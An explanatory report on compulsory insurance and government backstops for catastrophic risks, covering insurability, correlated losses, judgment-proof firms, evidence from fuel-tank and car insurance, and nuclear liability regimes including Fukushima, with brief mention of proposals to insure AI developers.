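# Compulsory insurance and government backstops for nuclear, terrorism and AI risk

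## Why private insurance fails for some new risks

Insurance is a contract in which a policyholder pays a small, certain sum (the premium) and an insurer promises to pay for a larger, uncertain loss. Private insurers cover most ordinary personal and business risks, but for a few activities they have refused cover or offered far less than the harm an accident could cause. Governments have responded by changing the law on who must pay, requiring firms to carry insurance, pooling an industry's money, or promising public money above a limit. In the United States, Congress acted on nuclear power in 1957 because utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance. The same problem arose with terrorism after September 11, 2001, when insurers stopped including terrorism cover in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

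### How an insurer makes money

Insurance relies on the law of large numbers. As an insurer covers more independent risks of the same kind, the average loss per policy becomes more predictable. Kunreuther (1998), in *Paying the Price*, gives the example of 100,000 wood-frame homes in California that suffer $20 million of fire damage in a year. If the next year is similar, insurers will pay an average of about $200 per home. They can charge each homeowner that amount plus expenses and profit without knowing which homes will burn.

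First-party insurance, such as a fire policy, pays for the policyholder's own loss. Third-party insurance, or liability insurance, pays for harm the policyholder does to others. Liability insurance is harder to price for a new technology, because the insurer has to guess both what will go wrong and whom the courts will hold liable.

The policyholder usually bears the first part of a loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a policy limit. Insurers buy reinsurance, which is insurance on the losses they have agreed to cover. In one contract that Kunreuther describes, the insurer pays the first $50 million of claims from a disaster, the reinsurer pays the next $50 million, and the insurer pays anything above $100 million. A $130 million disaster would cost the insurer $80 million and the reinsurer $50 million. Each band of losses is called a layer, and the layers together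 are called a tower. Much of the argument over nuclear and terrorism insurance is about who should cover the top layer.

### What makes a risk insurable

Kunreuther gives two conditions for a risk to be insurable. The insurer must be able to estimate how often the event will happen and how much it will cost, and it must be able to set a premium for each customer or class of customers. A risk that meets both conditions can still go uninsured if too few customers will pay a premium that covers the insurer's costs.

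A longer list, which the economist Baruch Berliner drew up in 1982, is in wide use. Schanz (2023), in *The Value of Insurance in a Changing Risk Landscape*, a report for the insurers' association in Geneva, sets out its nine criteria:

- Losses occur at random and independently of one another.
- The largest possible loss is one the insurer could survive.
- The average loss per event is moderate and predictable.
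- There are many policyholders exposed to the risk.
- Neither side knows much more about the risk than the other.
- The premium covers the expected cost and customers can afford it.
- The limits of the cover are clear and acceptable.
- The cover does not offend public policy, for instance by encouraging crime.
- The law permits it.

The requirement of equal knowledge guards against two problems. The first is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance. Suppose that half of all customers have a 10% chance of losing $100 and half have a 30% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge everyone the average expected loss, $20. The safer customers, who expect to lose only $10, don't buy. The riskier customers expect to lose $30, so the insurer loses an average of $10 on each policy it sells them.

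Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. In Kunreuther's example, customers have a 10% chance of losing $100 before they buy insurance and a 30% chance afterwards, so an insurer that charged $10 loses $20 per policy on average. Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer, capping the cover, or requiring precautions as a condition of sale. In 1865 the president of a Boston mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) agreed to renew a mill's policy at the same rate only if the mill added another pump.

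### A thousand separate losses and one shared cause

Berliner's first criterion, independence, matters more than the others, as a simple calculation shows. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each covering a $1 million loss with a 1% chance of occurring each year, it should expect ten losses a year, totaling $10 million.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, the yearly total stays close to that figure. The chance of more than 20 losses is about 0.15%, so $20 million in premiums and capital is enough for nearly any year. Now suppose that all 1,000 losses would have a single cause, such as a flaw in a component that every policyholder uses. Each policyholder's risk and the insurer's average yearly payout are unchanged, but the insurer now pays nothing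 in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other.

The table shows how this affects the price, assuming investors want 8% a year for putting their capital at risk. The prices exclude the insurer's other expenses.

| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation of the yearly loss | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
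| Bad year that the insurer must be able to pay for | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Capital required, besides premiums | $9.3 million | $917 million |
| Premium per policy | about $10,700 | about $83,300 |

A customer with an expected loss of $10,000 might well pay $10,700. Few would pay $83,300.

Selling more policies lowers the margin an insurer needs per policy only when the risks are independent. With 100,000 independent policies, the margin needed above expected losses falls from about $10,000 a policy to about $1,000. With one shared cause, it stays at $990,000 however many policies the insurer sells. *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?* (Cummins, 2006) derives the general result that capital per policy falls towards zero as independent risks accumulate, but not when the risks are correlated. Jaffee restates this result in a *Commentary* on that article. Real catastrophes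 lie between these two cases, since even a large earthquake leaves some houses undamaged.

Jaffee also notes that some losses have "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the total. An insurer that swaps a portfolio of one such risk for a half share in each of two may end up with more risk. That would help to explain why many insurers prefer to hold no catastrophe risk at all.

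### Three obstacles

A risk may be called "uninsurable" because it has no loss history, because its losses could exceed the insurance industry's capital, or because many losses could occur at once. These are different problems, and some are more serious than others, but people often use the word without saying which they mean.

A missing loss history is the reason people raise first about any new technology, but on its own it is probably the weakest of the three. It does raise premiums. Kunreuther reports a survey that gave hypothetical earthquake risks to underwriters, the staff who decide what to cover and at what price. When experts disagreed about the probability and the size of the loss was uncertain, underwriters asked for 1.43 to 1.77 times the premium they wanted for a well-understood risk. Each ratio rests on only 6 to 23 answers, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a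 mark-up of that order is small beside the eightfold one in the table. Jaffee points out that insurers covered telecommunications satellites from the first launch, with no record to go on. The Society of Actuaries' *What is (re)Insurable?* likewise treats it as an oversimplification to demand a quantified probability before selling cover, because a good enough estimate is usually possible.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, says insurers usually enter a new market by selling small, limited policies and waiting for claims data. That approach fails when the first claim could be ruinous. He also distinguishes risks that insurers know about but cannot measure well from risks that never occurred to them. In the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers, who had long modelled epidemics, coped fairly well. Property insurers took heavy losses on business interruption policies that many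 of them wrongly believed excluded pandemics. Trout concludes that insurers competently price the risks they have identified. This conclusion suits his employer, and he concedes that policy limits shielded nuclear and cyber insurers from the worst outcomes. Their record therefore supports only the weaker claim that insurers can price a capped share of a catastrophe's losses.

The size of losses becomes an obstacle to private insurance when a single event can cost more than insurers hold. Car insurers can pay a very large total every year because each claim is small and premiums cover the claims as they arrive. But the New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business. Losses that insurers survive can still push up the price of cover. *Disaster Zone* (Todd and Davies, 2006) reports that private insurers doubled or tripled many Florida homeowners' premiums after the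 hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. As a modern example, Schanz cites a Lloyd's of London scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Insurers would owe only part of that, but Schanz judges that the worst attacks on critical infrastructure could far exceed the capacity of the global industry.

The remaining problem is losses that arrive together. Pooling spreads the losses of a few policyholders over the many who had none, but in 2020 pandemic lockdowns closed businesses across whole economies at once, and few escaped. Correlated losses also create a timing problem. An insurer that set aside $10 million a year against the shared cause in the table would need a century to save $1 billion, and the loss might come in the third year. Brookings (2006) gives timing as the main reason a government can reinsure what private firms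 cannot, since a government can borrow after the event and collect the money later.

Arguably, none of these problems should stop private insurance. World capital markets are far larger than any single insurer, and an investor with a diversified portfolio could hold a small share of many catastrophe risks without much worry. Jaffee takes this argument seriously, noting that the United States had active private markets for hurricane, earthquake and terrorism risk in the early 1990s, and that Britain still had one for floods in 2006. He partly attributes insurers' reluctance to managers, who stand to lose their jobs if one bad year bankrupts the firm. He quotes the president of Allstate, a large American insurer, who said in 2005 that insurance is for frequent, inexpensive events and that the federal government should handle rare, enormous ones. Warren Buffett's companies and Lloyd's, which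 have different ownership structures, were willing to sell catastrophe cover. So "uninsurable" usually means that nobody will sell enough cover at a price buyers will pay, and whether that is true of a risk can depend on the institutions involved.

### Charity hazard

People and firms may also buy less insurance, or take less care, because they expect the government to pay after a disaster. Economists call this charity hazard. A government can announce in advance that it will not pay, but few will believe it if there would be many victims or the industry is vital.

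*Does Federal Disaster Assistance Reduce the Demand for Insurance Protection?* (Wharton Risk Center, 2015) found that a $1,000 rise in the average disaster grant to households in an American ZIP code cut the average amount of insurance that residents bought by up to $6,000. Other evidence is mixed, and in some American flood data insurance purchases rise with federal aid. The form of the aid seems to matter. *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Insurance* (Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues, 2010) compared Austria, which assures victims of partial relief, with Germany, where politicians decide after each disaster and may pay in full, and found that the design of relief significantly affected demand for private cover.

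If the public will pay for losses anyway, a government has reason to set the terms beforehand. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives three motives for doing so: to make an industry viable by making its insurance affordable, to use private money before public money, and to reduce the carelessness that an implicit promise of a bailout encourages.

### The instruments

Governments have five main instruments, and each works on a different part of the problem.

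Governments can change liability law, for example by directing all claims to one party or capping what that party owes. This makes the insured loss easier to price and sometimes smaller, but victims or taxpayers bear any losses above a cap.

Governments can impose an insurance mandate, which legally requires firms to hold insurance or equivalent funds as a condition of carrying on an activity. A mandate reaches firms that would otherwise go uninsured, including those with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. It also reduces adverse selection, because safer firms can no longer opt out.

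Insurers, or the firms at risk, can pool their money to carry a larger loss than any member could alone. But pooling does not make losses that share a cause independent of each other, so if one event strikes every member, the pool fails too.

A government backstop commits public money to losses above what private parties must bear. The two forms are public reinsurance and public indemnity. Suppose an accident costs $800 million and private insurers will cover only the first $500 million. Under public reinsurance, an insurer sells the firm an $800 million policy and the government reimburses the insurer for the last $300 million. Under public indemnity, the insurer sells a $500 million policy and the government pays the remaining $300 million of the firm's liabilities. The government pays the same amount either way, but under indemnity it deals directly with the firm. Trout prefers indemnity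 for AI because the government can then charge the firm a fee and raise it when the firm takes more risk, whereas reinsurance leaves an insurer in between.

Economists disagree about how far any government backstop should go. One contributor to a 2006 *Panel Discussion* on catastrophe insurance argued that only formal federal reinsurance would minimise government spending on disaster relief over the long run. Cummins would keep the government out of most catastrophe insurance markets, but allows that it may have a role in insuring against the very largest terrorist attacks if it charges for the cover. Jaffee worries that free or subsidised cover encourages people to expose themselves to danger.

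A mandate creates demand for insurance and a backstop creates supply, and either can exist without the other. US airlines have a mandate but no backstop. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* reports that, under the rules in force in 2022, they had to hold at least $20 million per aircraft against harm to people and property on the ground, through a policy or their own reserves. Private insurers could meet that demand without public help. The US terrorism programme is nearly the reverse, because the government reinsures insurers but federal law does not generally require businesses to buy the cover.

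If no insurer will sell the required policy and firms cannot fund the cover themselves, a mandate amounts to a ban on the activity. If insurance is available but not compulsory, few people may buy it. California set up a public earthquake insurer after the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and by 2006 fewer than 14% of eligible homeowners were buying its policies. Cummins had raised the possibility of making that cover compulsory. Jaffee objected that a state that forces people to buy from an insurer will find it hard to let that insurer go bankrupt, so the mandate would create an implicit government backstop.

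## What compulsory insurance does to safety

Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that accident victims will be compensated. Its effect on the number of accidents is harder to predict. A firm that has to buy cover must treat some of the harm it might do as a business cost, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. But cover also creates moral hazard, because an insured firm bears less of the loss from an accident.

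### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that liability law gives such a firm too little reason to be careful, because a court cannot collect more than the firm owns. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of harm, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on running it safely.

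For example, a firm with $100 million in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $10 million a year. By spending $2 million a year on care, the firm could halve the chance of an accident and reduce expected harm by $5 million, so the care is worth more than it costs.

Suppose the firm faces strict liability, meaning that it must pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. An accident would cost it its entire assets of 100. Its expected loss is 1 a year without care and 0.5 with care. The firm would be spending 2 to save 0.5, so it takes no care. It would need assets of more than 400 for care to save more than it costs.

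A negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took too little care, works somewhat better. Shavell explains that proper care removes the liability altogether under this rule, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. In the example, care would save the firm its whole expected loss, so assets of just over 200 would be enough to make it careful. A firm with assets of 100 would still take too little care.

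Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If he bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for liability he could otherwise escape through insolvency. In Shavell's model, people who dislike risk buy cover only if their assets exceed a critical level, and people who are indifferent to risk never buy it. So the parties least able to pay victims are the least likely to insure, which is a strong argument for making insurance compulsory.

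### What a mandate changes

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, modelled the usual form of mandate, in which a firm must show that its insurance cover and remaining assets together reach a required sum before it can carry on the activity. He assumed that insurers charge exactly the expected cost of claims. The table applies his model to the firm with assets of 100. In the last row, the law requires a policy for the full 1,000, whatever the firm owns.

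| | Firm's expected cost without care | Firm's expected cost with care | Saving from care | Does the firm spend 2 on care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Required sum of 300, insurer observes care | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Required sum of 1,000, insurer observes care | 10 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Policy for 1,000, insurer cannot observe care | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |

A full mandate solves the problem if the insurer can observe care, because the premium falls by the full reduction in expected harm. A limited mandate may achieve nothing. With a required sum of 300, the firm pays three times as much as under liability alone and is no safer. If the law instead required a policy of 300 on top of the firm's own 100, taking care would save the firm about 2, roughly what the care costs.

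Limited cover also gives the insurer less reason to check how careful its customers are. Suppose inspecting the firm costs 1 a year. With a required sum of 1,000, care saves 5 and costs 2, which leaves 3 to pay for the inspection. With a required sum of 500, care saves 2.5, which leaves only 0.5, so nobody pays for it. This matters a great deal for catastrophes, because insurers generally insist on low limits for them.

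A mandate can reduce safety if the insurer cannot observe how much care a firm takes. Under liability alone, a firm with assets of 500 spends 2 a year on care because that saves it 2.5. Once it must buy 1,000 of coverage at a price that ignores its conduct, it has nothing to lose from an accident, so it stops taking care and the risk of an accident doubles.

Shavell also identifies a less familiar form of moral hazard, which arises even when an accident could still bankrupt the insured firm. In his example, a person with $200,000 faces a possible liability of $1 million and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of coverage. An accident would bankrupt him with or without the policy, but after paying the premium he has only $170,000 left to lose, so he takes less care than he would uninsured.

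A mandate can still do some good when insurers cannot observe care, because it discourages activities that aren't worth their risk. Suppose the activity earns the firm with assets of 100 a profit of 8 a year. Under liability alone, the firm goes ahead because its own expected loss is only 1, although the expected harm is 10. A premium of 10 would stop it. If the insurer could observe care, the firm would pay 5 in premiums and 2 for care, and would go ahead with care for a remaining profit of 1.

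A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. This keeps out the poorest firms, which have the least incentive to be careful, and doesn't make the remaining firms less careful. But it also excludes firms whose activity is worthwhile. Shavell proved that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. When they can't, either may be better. His example in favour of asset requirements depends on a precaution that costs 2.49 and saves 2.50, so it shows only that an asset requirement can be better.

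Shavell argues that the best coverage requirement for individuals may be well below the full harm, because some people who ought to take part in an activity can't afford the premium. He recommends requiring full coverage for firms, which can borrow against future profits, provided insurers can observe how much care they take. When a firm's potential victims are its own customers, he thinks insurance requirements usually do more harm than good, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product.

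The model also assumes that care prevents accidents but doesn't affect their size. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reversed that assumption and found that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties could be the best policy. The example may explain this finding, since a firm with assets of 100 loses all of them whether it does 1,000 of harm or 500, and so gains nothing by containing an accident.

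### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurance can improve safety comes from American petrol stations. Steel fuel tanks corrode underground, and leaks can contaminate drinking water. Many stations are small businesses that could not afford to clean up a large leak. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring tank owners to carry at least $1 million of cover per leak, either from a private insurer or from a state fund.

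Private cover was scarce and expensive, and station owners protested that the rule would put them out of business. Many states responded by setting up funds, paid for mostly by a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon. Owners typically paid $100 per tank per year, however old or leaky the tank was. The funds were supposed to cover only owners who met technical standards, but an EPA official said administrators were reluctant to withhold money. Owners and legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and a refusal would have left the pollution in the ground.

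By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether private insurance reduced leaks, comparing Michigan with Illinois and with Indiana, which also kept its fund, from 1990 to 2003.

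Private insurers charged much more for riskier tanks. One large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997, one of three insurers refused to cover a typical station with unprotected steel tanks from 1975, and the other two charged $3,800 and $5,610. Coverage for a station with new fibreglass tanks cost between $825 and $1,350. An earlier leak also raised the premium.

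| | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −60.6% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46.2% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49.0% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But they fell further in Michigan than in Illinois, by an extra 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities per year, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years. At $125,000 per clean-up, that saved about $400 million.

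About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. These stations cut their average number of tanks by 16%, while the average hardly changed in the other two states. The rest came from stations that closed. The stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more than those that closed in Illinois, though they did not make up a larger share of the state's stations.

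The estimate of 3,000 is probably too high. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more to gain from the federal deadline. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 facilities. Compared with that, the actual rate of 2.56 would mean roughly 2,000 leaks avoided. That is still a large effect, but only one state switched, and the study's margins of error account only for mistakes in recording leaks, not for the chance that Michigan would have improved faster for some other reason.

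Yin and colleagues doubt that privately insured owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down, because owners who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and the loss of their cover, and inspectors examined tanks when a station closed. They ask other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that have since closed their funds.

Owners in all three states had the same duty to carry cover throughout the period, so the study measures what happened when owners began to pay prices that reflected their risk, not the effect of an insurance mandate. Shavell's logic still applies, because an insurer can easily check a tank's age and material. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can succeed here where fines do not, because small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt.

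### Compulsory car insurance

The evidence from car insurance is less encouraging. Massachusetts made it compulsory in 1927, and 45 states had done so by 1997. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Their main finding, repeated in the journal version (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004), was that insurance made drivers less careful and more people died.

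Cohen and Dehejia studied whether traffic deaths rose when states made insurance compulsory and the share of uninsured drivers fell. They treated this drop as a natural experiment because states with many uninsured drivers differ in other ways from states with few, so simply comparing them would be misleading. The result therefore depends on the drivers who bought insurance only because the law required it. Those drivers may have had few assets and may not resemble drivers in general. *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the work from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), suggests that drivers might go a little faster, skip their seat belts or drive more when an accident would cost them less.

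Cohen and Dehejia expected the laws to make drivers who stayed uninsured more careful, since an accident would now reveal that they were breaking the law. If so, the laws prevented some deaths but caused others, and the method would understate the harm caused by insurance itself. An earlier study by Derrig and colleagues (2001) found no significant effect on deaths.

Cohen and Dehejia also examined no-fault laws, which make drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries and limit victims' right to sue. They estimated that these limits on liability raised deaths by about 6%, although the NBER summary gives about 10%. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether no-fault laws raised or lowered deaths, and had not separated the effect of these laws from that of compulsory insurance, which many states introduced at the same time.

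Requiring more cover may also increase deaths. *On the Road Again* studied American states from 1982 to 2006 and found higher death rates where states raised the minimum insurance drivers had to buy. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the extra cover made drivers less careful.

The contrast with fuel tanks fits Shavell's model fairly well. A car insurer can check a driver's record, but it can't easily see whether the driver is speeding or tired on a particular evening. It is more surprising that insurance affects how carefully people drive at all, since bad drivers risk their own lives. A company whose accidents mainly hurt strangers has even less reason of its own to be careful. Compulsory car insurance may still be good policy because it compensates victims, but the evidence undermines any general claim that mandates improve safety.

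### Insurers as private regulators

Legal scholars also debate more broadly whether insurers can act as regulators. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that they can. Insurers already have to estimate how much harm an activity will do and decide which precautions are worthwhile, much as a regulator does. When they receive a claim, they have to verify the harm and work out who caused it, much as a court does. Supporters point to insurers that enforce safety codes, audit their customers or pay for safety research. American nuclear insurers, for example, inspect the reactors they cover.

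In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) are sceptical that insurance often reduces harm. Trout collects the sceptics' examples, which include insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged policyholders to hide information or tick boxes to avoid liability. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often, and a list of examples can't settle that.

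In a December 2025 article, Trout tries to work out when each side is right by asking whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their policies create. If they do, he says insurance has a "net regulatory effect".

Compulsory insurance can improve safety only if firms are taking too little care for a reason that insurance could correct. They may be judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. They may also face competition that punishes spending on safety, expect a government bailout, or have overconfident managers. Trout sees the most room for improvement when a catastrophe would hurt outsiders, and less when accidents are small or hurt a firm's own customers, because the market already punishes carelessness in those cases.

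Insurers must then be able and willing to change what firms do. They can leave part of each loss with the firm, require precautions, charge riskier firms more and monitor how firms behave. How well they do this depends on the firms, the kind of risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Trout uses this framework to argue for requiring AI developers to carry insurance, while critics cite the disappointing record of cyber insurance.

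Fuel tanks meet Trout's conditions almost perfectly. Many stations were too small to pay for a serious leak, and insurers could see which tanks were likely to fail. Leaks were also frequent and fairly cheap, so insurers soon learned whether their prices were right. Insurers get no such feedback from catastrophes and will cover only part of the loss. The evidence from fuel tanks is therefore least useful for catastrophic risks, where Trout thinks insurance could do the most good.

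Trout finds that insurers do most to reduce harm when the law makes one party liable for an accident, regardless of fault. An insurer has little reason to inspect a firm if the courts may hold the firm's supplier liable instead.

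## How nuclear law decides who is liable

A reactor accident could produce lawsuits against the utility that ran the plant, the firm that designed it, the builder and the makers of its components. In the 1950s nobody could tell which of them a court would hold liable, or for how much. Congress opened nuclear power to private firms in 1954. Two years later, industry spokesmen told Congress they would have to withdraw unless it limited their liability, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Western European governments agreed on a nuclear liability treaty in Paris in 1960.

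Most countries with reactors now have similar liability rules. An OECD presentation (2012) lists five: strict liability, exclusive liability of the operator, a limit on the amount of liability, compulsory financial security and a time limit on claims. Most systems also send all claims from an accident to one court.

### What each rule does

Under strict liability, an insurer doesn't have to guess how a court would judge the operator's conduct and can focus on the chance of an accident and the likely harm. Victims also benefit, because proving that negligence caused a reactor accident could take years. But the insurer will probably pay more claims, and safety may suffer somewhat. In Shavell's model, an operator whose assets can't cover the harm has more reason to be careful under a negligence rule than under strict liability.

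Channelling directs all liability to the operator and shields its suppliers. Insurers therefore know how much they could lose. Suppose a group of insurers is willing to risk $500 million on one accident. If victims can sue the operator and four suppliers, the group might sell each of the five only $100 million of cover, in case a court holds them all liable. If the court blames only the operator, insurance pays victims $100 million. With channelling, the group can put the full $500 million into the operator's policy. But victims can no longer pursue a wealthy supplier's own assets, and the supplier has less to lose from selling a dangerous part.

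A liability cap limits the total that victims can collect. It mainly protects the operator's owners and lenders from losses above the insurance policy's limit. Insurers benefit less because the policy limit already protects them. The cap also lets a government require insurance for everything the operator could owe. Victims bear the losses above the cap unless the public pays, and an operator rich enough to pay more than the cap has less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

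Victims can't collect compensation from an operator that has no money, so governments also require operators to hold insurance or other security. This gives insurers reliable customers. Setting the required amount is difficult because demanding more cover than insurers will sell could stop the nuclear industry. In 1957 Congress told reactor owners to buy as much liability cover as the private market offered, so insurers in effect set the amount.

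Nuclear law limits how long after an accident victims can claim. Radiation can cause cancer decades later, but insurers don't want to hold money indefinitely for claims that may never come. The original Paris treaty generally gave victims ten years. The revised version allows thirty years for death and injury, but anyone who falls ill after that has no claim against the operator.

People who fall ill in time to claim may still find that earlier claimants have taken all the money. This is one reason to send every claim to the same court. Under the American law that the Supreme Court reviewed in 1978, if claims might exceed the cap, victims could receive no more than 15% of the fund in total until a court approved a plan for sharing it, including with people who were not yet ill. Using one court also spares insurers from conflicting judgments. Under the treaties, claims generally go to a court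 in the country where the accident happened, so a victim across the border may have to claim abroad.

### Legal and economic channelling

Suppose a defective valve causes an accident at a nuclear plant. Under the nuclear treaties, the neighbours can sue only the operator. Lawyers call this legal channelling. In the United States, the neighbours can also sue the valve maker under state law, but the operator's insurance and any government indemnity also cover the valve maker. This is called economic channelling. The cap on liability applies to all the defendants together, so suing the valve maker doesn't increase the total available.

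The American approach leaves more of ordinary law in place. The US Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that the Act operates on top of the law of the state where the accident happens. This was a problem for victims because states might apply different standards of fault. In 1966 Congress considered imposing strict liability by federal statute. To interfere less with state law, it instead required everyone covered by the Act's insurance or indemnity to give up their legal defences after a sufficiently serious accident.

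The Act calls such an accident an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Roughly, this is one that releases a substantial amount of radiation beyond the site and has caused, or will probably cause, substantial damage there. The federal nuclear regulator decides whether an accident qualifies. If it does, a defendant cannot argue that it took proper care or that the victim was careless. It also cannot rely on a shorter state deadline for suing if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury.

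The Supreme Court thought this waiver protected victims better than the usual form of strict liability, which has exceptions for natural disasters and the acts of third parties. But victims must still prove that the accident caused their injuries, which is difficult for a common cancer. The waiver also applies only to accidents that meet the threshold, and the regulator decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not.

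Since 1988, Congress has allowed federal district courts to hear every lawsuit over liability to the public from a nuclear incident, whether or not the incident counts as extraordinary.

### The nuclear conventions

The Paris Convention mainly covers western Europe, and a supplementary convention signed in Brussels adds public money for compensation. The Vienna Convention of 1963 has broadly similar rules but is open to countries worldwide. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), which took effect in 2015, is open to members of either system and to other countries with suitable laws. It requires its members to contribute to an international fund after an accident.

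| | Minimum compensation within the country | Money from other members |
|---|---|---|
| Paris and Brussels, as revised | €700 million from the operator, then government money up to €1.2 billion | Up to €300 million more |
| Vienna, 1963 | $5 million, at the 1963 gold price | None |
| Vienna, as revised in 1997 | 300 million SDRs | None |
| CSC | 300 million SDRs | A fund whose size depends on the membership |

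A Special Drawing Right (SDR) is a unit of account whose value the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies. In January 2023, 300 million SDRs were worth roughly $425 million. A country that has joined only the original Vienna Convention can still set a far lower liability cap.

Governments agreed on the revised Paris rules in 2004, but these took effect only on 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the Paris Convention on Nuclear Third Party Liability*. They provide more money, for more victims and more kinds of damage. The total per accident is €1.5 billion, including the operator's €700 million, under the treaty text, the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party Liability*. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* describes the operator's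 share as "complemented" by up to €1.5 billion of public funds, which can suggest a higher total.

Suppose an accident causes €2 billion of harm in a country that applies only the minimum amounts. The operator's insurers pay the first €700 million and the country's government pays the next €500 million. All the member governments together pay another €300 million. The treaties provide nothing for the remaining €500 million.

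Countries can make their operators liable for more than the treaty requires. Britain raised its liability cap from £140 million to €700 million when the new rules took effect. According to a legal briefing by Dobson, the cap then rises annually over five years to €1.2 billion. If the steps are equal, it stands at €1.1 billion in 2026. British operators will eventually be liable for the layer that the treaty would otherwise leave to their government.

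The United States belongs to the CSC even though it does not use legal channelling. The convention makes an exception for American law, so long as the country keeps certain rules it had in 1995. These include strict liability when there is substantial off-site damage, indemnity for any liable party other than the operator, and at least 1 billion SDRs of cover for an accident at a civilian power plant. The Department of Energy values US membership partly because the convention protects American firms that sell nuclear equipment abroad.

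### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan is the best test of a system without a cap on liability. Its law makes the operator exclusively liable, without proof of fault and for an unlimited amount, but requires only limited financial security. World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws* reported that the required amount would double from ¥60 billion to ¥120 billion in 2010. In March 2011, the tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, operated by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

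The plant's financial security included an indemnity contract with the government for risks that private insurers would not cover, such as earthquakes and tsunamis. Japanese law excuses an operator from liability after an exceptionally severe natural disaster, but the government did not accept that the tsunami qualified, so TEPCO owed far more compensation than its financial security covered.

The compensation figures in this table come from TEPCO's monthly progress report, *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). The figure for fund grants comes from a notice to investors, TEPCO (2026).

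| | ¥ billion |
|---|---|
| Security required for the plant | 120 |
| Compensation expected in October 2011 | 1,011 |
| Compensation expected in March 2026 | 13,758 |
| Compensation paid by 31 July 2026 | 11,737 |
| Received under government indemnity contracts | 189 |
| Grants received from the state-created fund by August 2026 | 11,552 |

The required security would have covered about 1% of the compensation paid so far. About a third of that compensation was for decontamination and related work, but the rest is still 66 times the security. At ¥160 to the dollar, total compensation is about $73 billion, more than 40 times what the revised Paris and Brussels conventions guarantee.

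The estimate also kept growing. Seven months after the accident, TEPCO expected to pay about ¥1 trillion. It now expects to pay nearly fourteen times as much, because the government has widened the criteria for compensation and the clean-up has continued. Even after the accident, an insurer would have struggled to price an unlimited policy.

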